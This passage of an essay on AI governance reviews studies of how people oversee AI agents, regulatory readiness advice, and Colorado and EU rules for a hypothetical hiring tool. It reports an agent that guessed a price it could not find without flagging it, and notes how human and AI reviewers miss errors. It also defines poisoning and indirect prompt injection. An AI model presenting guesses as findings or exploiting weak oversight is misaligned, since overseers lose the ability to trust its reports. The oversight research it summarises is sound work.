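In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject actions proposed by an AI agent. Those who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Another group, which saw the relevant evidence organised around the likely consequences, still approved 24%.

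More information can also make people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve people, of an agent that uses a web browser. One task was to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it, and only three of the six participants noticed. The researchers later designed a display that helped people find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to accuracy. When people using it missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In the second study, participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

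Results from real work are scarcer. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person working with a team of AI agents detected 12% of the agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. The agents caught many of the errors themselves, so these figures are better than they look. The person was most useful for tasks that needed scientific judgement, such as noticing that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong crystal structure.

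People aren't especially good at checking other people's work either. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), scientific reviewers in controlled trials found between a quarter and a third of the errors that researchers had planted in manuscripts, and training helped little. Checking a refund is easier than checking a scientific paper, so the rate may not carry over. If it did, a reviewer who caught a third of errors would stop only two wrong refunds every three days under the spending limit. Even checking all 1,000 requests would catch only about seven of the 20 errors.

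Isom's best reply would be that an organisation with unreliable reviewers needs to know how unreliable they are. An approval step may catch half the errors or hardly any, and the organisation can find out by planting errors and counting how many are caught. Reviewers' performance also depends on things the organisation can change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The retailer could try two approval screens and keep the one on which its staff catch more bad refunds.

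The evidence weakens any advice that simply puts a person in charge of each decision. Spending limits, narrow permissions and reversible actions don't depend on a tired reviewer noticing a problem, so they should come first where possible. Testing in advance also can't replace oversight during operation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that agents are flexible by design, so nobody can list every way they might fail. Governance tests have the same limitation, and organisations would need to repeat them as agents and staff change.

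It is uncertain how far the experiments apply to a particular workplace. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers have only begun to examine how people oversee AI in real settings. A reviewer who handles refunds every day may do better than a volunteer seeing a task for the first time, or may get bored and do worse.

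AI reviewers could take over some of the checking. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer that could look up only one line of a financial statement picked the faulty line 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice. But several AI reviewers may make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. A retailer that used one model to issue refunds and a similar model to check them would need to test that reviewer with planted errors too.

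## Preparing for AI regulation before the rules settle

Isom also advises companies to put AI governance in place before lawmakers settle the rules. This regulatory readiness means having the inventory, controls and records that present or expected rules would require. Web searches turn up no article or speech on compliance under her name, so the best evidence of her advice is her podcast and a short course she teaches.

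### Advice after a revoked order

Isom set out her position in February 2025 in *Dominique Shelton-Leipzig and Pamela Isom*, an episode of AI or Not. President Trump had revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI a few weeks earlier. Isom said that people had become very nervous and asked her guest whether they should be concerned. Shelton-Leipzig, a privacy lawyer whose new company advises chief executives and boards, answered that companies already know what accurate work looks like and don't need a law to know that their AI should meet the same standard.

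Isom agreed. Partly restating her guest's argument, she said companies should protect their assets and whatever else is critical to them "irrespective of what's happening in Washington". At the end of the episode, she said that people often call regulation a burden, but that this burden is nothing compared with the cost of not doing AI right.

The revoked order mattered less to most companies than the nervousness suggested, because executive orders mainly direct federal agencies and this one put almost no direct duties on private companies that only used AI. Foreign law still applied, and Shelton-Leipzig pointed out that the EU's ban on certain uses of AI had taken effect on 2 February, days before the recording, and that a company hoping to grow abroad shouldn't build something it can't use there.

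The five parts of her own programme spell "trust": triage of AI uses by risk, "righteous" data that the company has the right to use, uninterrupted testing, supervision by a person, and technical documentation. Isom added that a company should get one alert when a model goes wrong and another if nobody responds to the first.

Several of the guest's figures are unreliable. She said that companies with inaccurate AI are "400% less successful", but no ordinary measure of success can fall by more than 100%. She counted 17 prohibited uses of AI in the EU, but Article 5 of the 2024 AI Act lists eight, so she may have counted their parts separately. Her count of 100 countries with AI legislation must include many with only voluntary frameworks, because few countries outside the EU had a general AI law at the time.

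Her main example was a London delivery company whose chatbot swore at a customer and called the company the worst in the world. She blamed "drift", a gradual change in how a model behaves. The details match DPD's chatbot in January 2024, and in that case the customer had asked it to swear. Her story is more useful for showing how the company handled the complaint. The customer wrote to the email address beside the chatbot, nobody read the message for 48 hours, and he then posted the exchange online.

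### What Isom teaches

Isom teaches *AI Strategy & Governance*, a two-hour UMBC Training Centers webinar for executives, managers and others responsible for AI planning or compliance. The course is meant to teach participants to identify the parts of an AI strategy, recognise common organisational problems and explain why governance should be lightweight. Participants need no technical background. They use a handout called a matrix to assess their own organisation and then a fictional case, and leave with a checklist.

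The course draws on three documents and covers them in one of its six segments, along with definitions and federal policy. That leaves time to explain what the documents are for, but not how to apply them.

NIST published the Generative AI Profile in 2024. This voluntary guidance applies the agency's general framework for AI risk to systems that produce text, images or other content. It describes twelve risks, including false output, leaks of personal data and problems inherited from suppliers, and suggests more than 200 actions in response. An organisation that follows it would list its generative AI systems, test them before use, track where content came from and have a way to report incidents.

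NIST's adversarial taxonomy, which the agency updated in 2025, classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and by the stage of the system's life at which they happen. For example, "poisoning" corrupts the data or model during training, while "indirect prompt injection" hides instructions in a web page or document that the AI later reads. The taxonomy doesn't set requirements, but a company can use its categories to check which attacks its own tools are exposed to.

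The third document, ISO/IEC 42001, is the most demanding. It is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. The organisation must set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks to itself and effects on other people, and justify which of the standard's 38 listed controls it uses. It must also audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An outside body can certify the management system, but the certificate doesn't show that any particular AI product is accurate or safe.

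The course page also lists Isom as principal investigator on an energy project under "DOE SBIR", the Department of Energy's small-business research programme. This detail was missing from the record of her microgrid work, though the page gives no award number or amount.

### Measuring readiness

Evan Benjamin, a consultant who helps companies comply with EU rules, thinks most organisations overestimate how ready they are. In *Evan Benjamin and Pamela Isom*, an episode of AI or Not released on 30 December 2025, he proposed scoring their readiness from 0 to 100, with separate scales for government, large companies and small ones. He would ask how often they test their AI, at what stage, and how many of their staff really understand it. He guessed that most would score in the 40s or 50s, but said this was his personal opinion.

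Isom agreed that organisations need such a model but wanted to split readiness into many components. She would also tie each use of AI to a level of maturity, so that an organisation might be ready to use AI to help draft a contract bid but not for riskier tasks. She suggested starting with CMMI, an older scheme that rates how consistently an organisation carries out its processes. One unit would develop a process and the rest of the organisation would repeat it.

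She also remembered that such schemes could become burdensome. In her experience, people using ITIL, a set of practices for running IT services, "had a tendency to get lost in the so much". She therefore argues for "lightweight governance", by which she means governance that is efficient and involves little bureaucracy but doesn't cut corners.

Surveys of corporate boards give Benjamin some support. EqualAI's *AI Governance Playbook for Boards*, from a nonprofit that sells governance training, collects results from 2025 surveys by the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) and Deloitte:

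| What directors or executives reported | Share |
|---|---|
| The full board sets aside time to discuss AI | 62% (28% in 2023) |
| The board has limited or no knowledge or experience of AI | 66% |
| The board has adopted an AI governance framework | 36% |
| The board has audited where the company uses AI | 23% |
| The board has an established AI education plan for directors | 18% |
| The board has set AI measures for management to report | 6% |

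Boards have started talking about AI much faster than they have found out where their companies use it. Two-thirds of respondents admitted to knowing little, which suggests that many directors are aware of the problem, and the surveys don't show that boards overestimate their readiness.

A readiness score can also miss bad data. Isom's summary of her January 2026 episode with Tony Carrato, a security specialist, calls data integrity a "blind spot". It recommends tracking where data came from and who has handled it, agreeing which system holds the official version, and testing whether backups can be restored. The summary doesn't make clear which speaker said this, but it fits what Isom has said since her time in government. *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier on Schneier on Security, describes even an "undo" button as a simple integrity measure because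 it can reverse an accidental loss. Integrity matters for AI because a model can produce a confident answer from a corrupted record, and a company that guards only against theft won't notice the corruption.

### AI that arrives in an update

A company first has to know that it uses AI. Chad Ratashak, who trains law firms and small businesses in AI risk, argued in AI or Not's *Chad Ratashak and Pamela Isom* (2026) that a company that makes no decision about AI is still using it, without a policy or training, because suppliers have added AI features to search engines, office software and video calls. He and Isom were planning joint work for government contractors, so he isn't a neutral source, but anyone who has opened a recent version of these products can confirm that they include AI features.

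His best example was meeting transcripts. Some tools send them to every attendee by default, including whatever people said before the meeting began. Transcripts can also leave out an objection or attribute a decision to the wrong person, so he wouldn't accept them as board minutes. Isom said that companies of every size should revisit their transcription policies. She avoids AI summaries of her own meetings because they omit things she considers important.

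Isom also talked about "shadow AI", the use of AI tools without the employer's approval. She thought people turn to it when they need information quickly and believe the company disapproves. She recommended allowing AI where possible, training people to use it, and explaining any restrictions. She pointed out that inventories which used to list laptops, servers and databases must now also include agents and coding assistants.

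Houlihan adds that a check at the time of purchase may be of little use in assessing an AI feature that the supplier introduces later. Someone has to be responsible for deciding when to check again.

### One company and one tool

Suppose a building-supplies company in Denver has 150 employees and a small office in Dublin. It gets 600 job applications a year and has long used the same recruitment software. An update adds an AI feature that ranks applicants, although no one at the company chose to buy AI.

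The company lists the ranking feature in its inventory separately from the software that contains it. The entry records the supplier, the data the feature uses, the decisions it influences and how to switch it off.

The head of recruitment is a better owner than the IT department, because she will see the consequences of poor rankings and can stop using them.

**Risk assessment.** EqualAI suggests treating AI involved in employment decisions as potentially high risk. The owner mainly worries that recruiters will never read a good application that the tool ranks low. She runs last year's 600 applications through it, and it puts 25% of the men (100 of 400) and 15% of the women (30 of 200) in the top group. The women's rate is 60% of the men's, and a long-standing rule of thumb in US employment practice treats anything under 80% as a warning sign. The gap is a good reason not to rely on the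 rankings until the supplier has explained them, though it doesn't prove that the tool discriminates, since the applicants may have differed in experience.

As controls, she turns off automatic rejection, has recruiters read a random sample of low-ranked applications, and repeats the comparison every few months. The tool handles fewer than two applications a day, so it would make little sense to test it "every second of every minute of every day", as Shelton-Leipzig wanted companies to do with AI.

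The company keeps the supplier's description, the test results, the approval, and a log of each ranking and the recruiter's final decision. It also keeps the original applications, because an AI summary may contain mistakes.

The owner doesn't need a lawyer or a certificate for any of these steps, which together might take a few days. They are roughly what Isom's idea of lightweight governance would look like in a company of this size.

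### The law in December 2026

Colorado is the most immediate test of this preparation. The state passed the country's first comprehensive AI law in 2024 but never enforced it. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that legislators moved the law's effective date from February to 30 June 2026 amid criticism from industry. The law also drew a federal legal challenge. In May 2026, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it.

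The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* explains that these decisions include hiring, promotion and pay. The Denver company can't claim an exemption based on its size, because the new version has none for small businesses that deploy such tools, according to Alston & Bird. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

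The company's preparation gets it part of the way:

| What the company has | How it helps in Colorado | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | Identifies a tool the law may cover | A judgement on whether the rankings "materially influence" hiring |
| Supplier's description | Developers must tell deployers about intended uses and types of data | A request to the supplier for anything left out |
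| Log of rankings and decisions | Supplies the facts for explaining a rejection | A plain-language explanation within 30 days, and storage for three years |
| Recruiters who read applications | Provides people who could carry out a human review | A way for applicants to request a review or correct their data |
| Risk assessment | Shows where the tool may be unfair | Clear notice to applicants before the company uses the tool |

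Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes the developers' duty to supply information. Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* covers the notice and the 30-day limit, and Particle News' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* covers the three-year period and the rights to correction and review. The explanations will be the most work. If the company hires 30 of its 600 applicants and the rankings influenced every rejection, it will have to write 570 explanations a year.

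The EU AI Act applies because of the Dublin office. Its strictest duties on deployers cover high-risk uses, including recruitment, but the EU has delayed them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission originally proposed that the duties start by December 2027 at the latest for uses like recruitment. Once these duties start, deployers will have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants about it.

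Other parts of the Act apply now. Elevate Consult, a consultancy, warns that many organisations heard about the delay and wrongly put off all work on the law, although the transparency rules in Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. Deployers must, for instance, label deepfakes and tell people when they use a system to recognise their emotions. A simple ranking tool triggers neither duty. But EqualAI lists "sentiment analysis during interviews" among the ways companies use AI in hiring, and the EU has banned employers from inferring emotions from people's faces or voices since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. If the tool's next update adds that feature, the company might be able to use it lawfully in Denver but not in Dublin. This is a good reason to keep an inventory that records where each feature is switched on.

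Other states have their own rules for deployers. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people when they use AI in hiring decisions. California's employment rules require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, so a company that also recruits there would do better to keep all such data for four years than to maintain two retention schedules.

The best-known state laws don't bind this company because they apply to large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. California's SB 53 requires these developers to publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. A deployer doesn't have to write a framework, but it may find the published ones useful when questioning a supplier.

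### Whether early preparation pays off

Colorado's repeal of its 2024 AI law complicates the advice to prepare early. The law would have required deployers to run risk-management programmes. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes how the new law replaced this broad approach with requirements for notice, record-keeping and human review. A company that had already paid for the old law's annual impact assessments spent money on something Colorado no longer requires.

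How much a voluntary standard helps a company in court depends on the state. According to GLACIS (2026), a vendor, following NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 is no longer a codified defence in Colorado. EqualAI's playbook cites the repealed Colorado law as a reason to use those standards, so boards relying on the playbook would have outdated advice. By contrast, Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, can protect a company that finds its own violation through testing, including red teaming, or, if it substantially follows NIST's Generative AI Profile, through internal review.

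A second objection is that standards produce paperwork. In Lowenstein Sandler's *AI Governance Is Not Policy, It Is Infrastructure* (2026), two lawyers recall that the best advisers in the early years of data protection were those who understood the evidence that systems produce, such as logs and support tickets, rather than those who wrote the longest policies. The Denver company could have an excellent policy on human review and still have a log showing that one recruiter rejected 200 people in four minutes. Isom's preference for lightweight governance and for testing whether approvals work partly answers this objection, although a two-hour course can't show whether her clients put this into practice.

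In *The State of AI Governance 2026*, Manimbo makes the common argument that specific requirements will keep changing but a well-documented, risk-based programme can survive the changes. He works for Schellman, an audit firm that benefits when companies seek certification, but the Denver example mostly supports him. The inventory, the supplier's description and the log cost little. They would have been useful under Colorado's old law, are useful under its new one and will be useful when the EU's delayed duties take effect. A company should postpone expensive documents written for one statute until that statute is settled.

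The harder problem is that Isom starts from the idea that a company should protect what it depends on. This gives the company good reasons to test its tools and back up its data, but almost no reason to write to 570 rejected applicants explaining what part a computer played, or to let them correct a mistake. Those duties protect people outside the company, and companies generally adopt them because a legislature makes them. Isom's advice is sound for the work that a company's own interests justify, but someone also has to check what the law requires.

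That person may need the records sooner than expected. FTI Consulting's *Navigating America’s Fast-Changing AI Regulatory Landscape* reports that state attorneys general have begun demanding documents on how companies govern their models. FTI sells help with such inquiries, but a company that receives one can't create last year's log after the fact.
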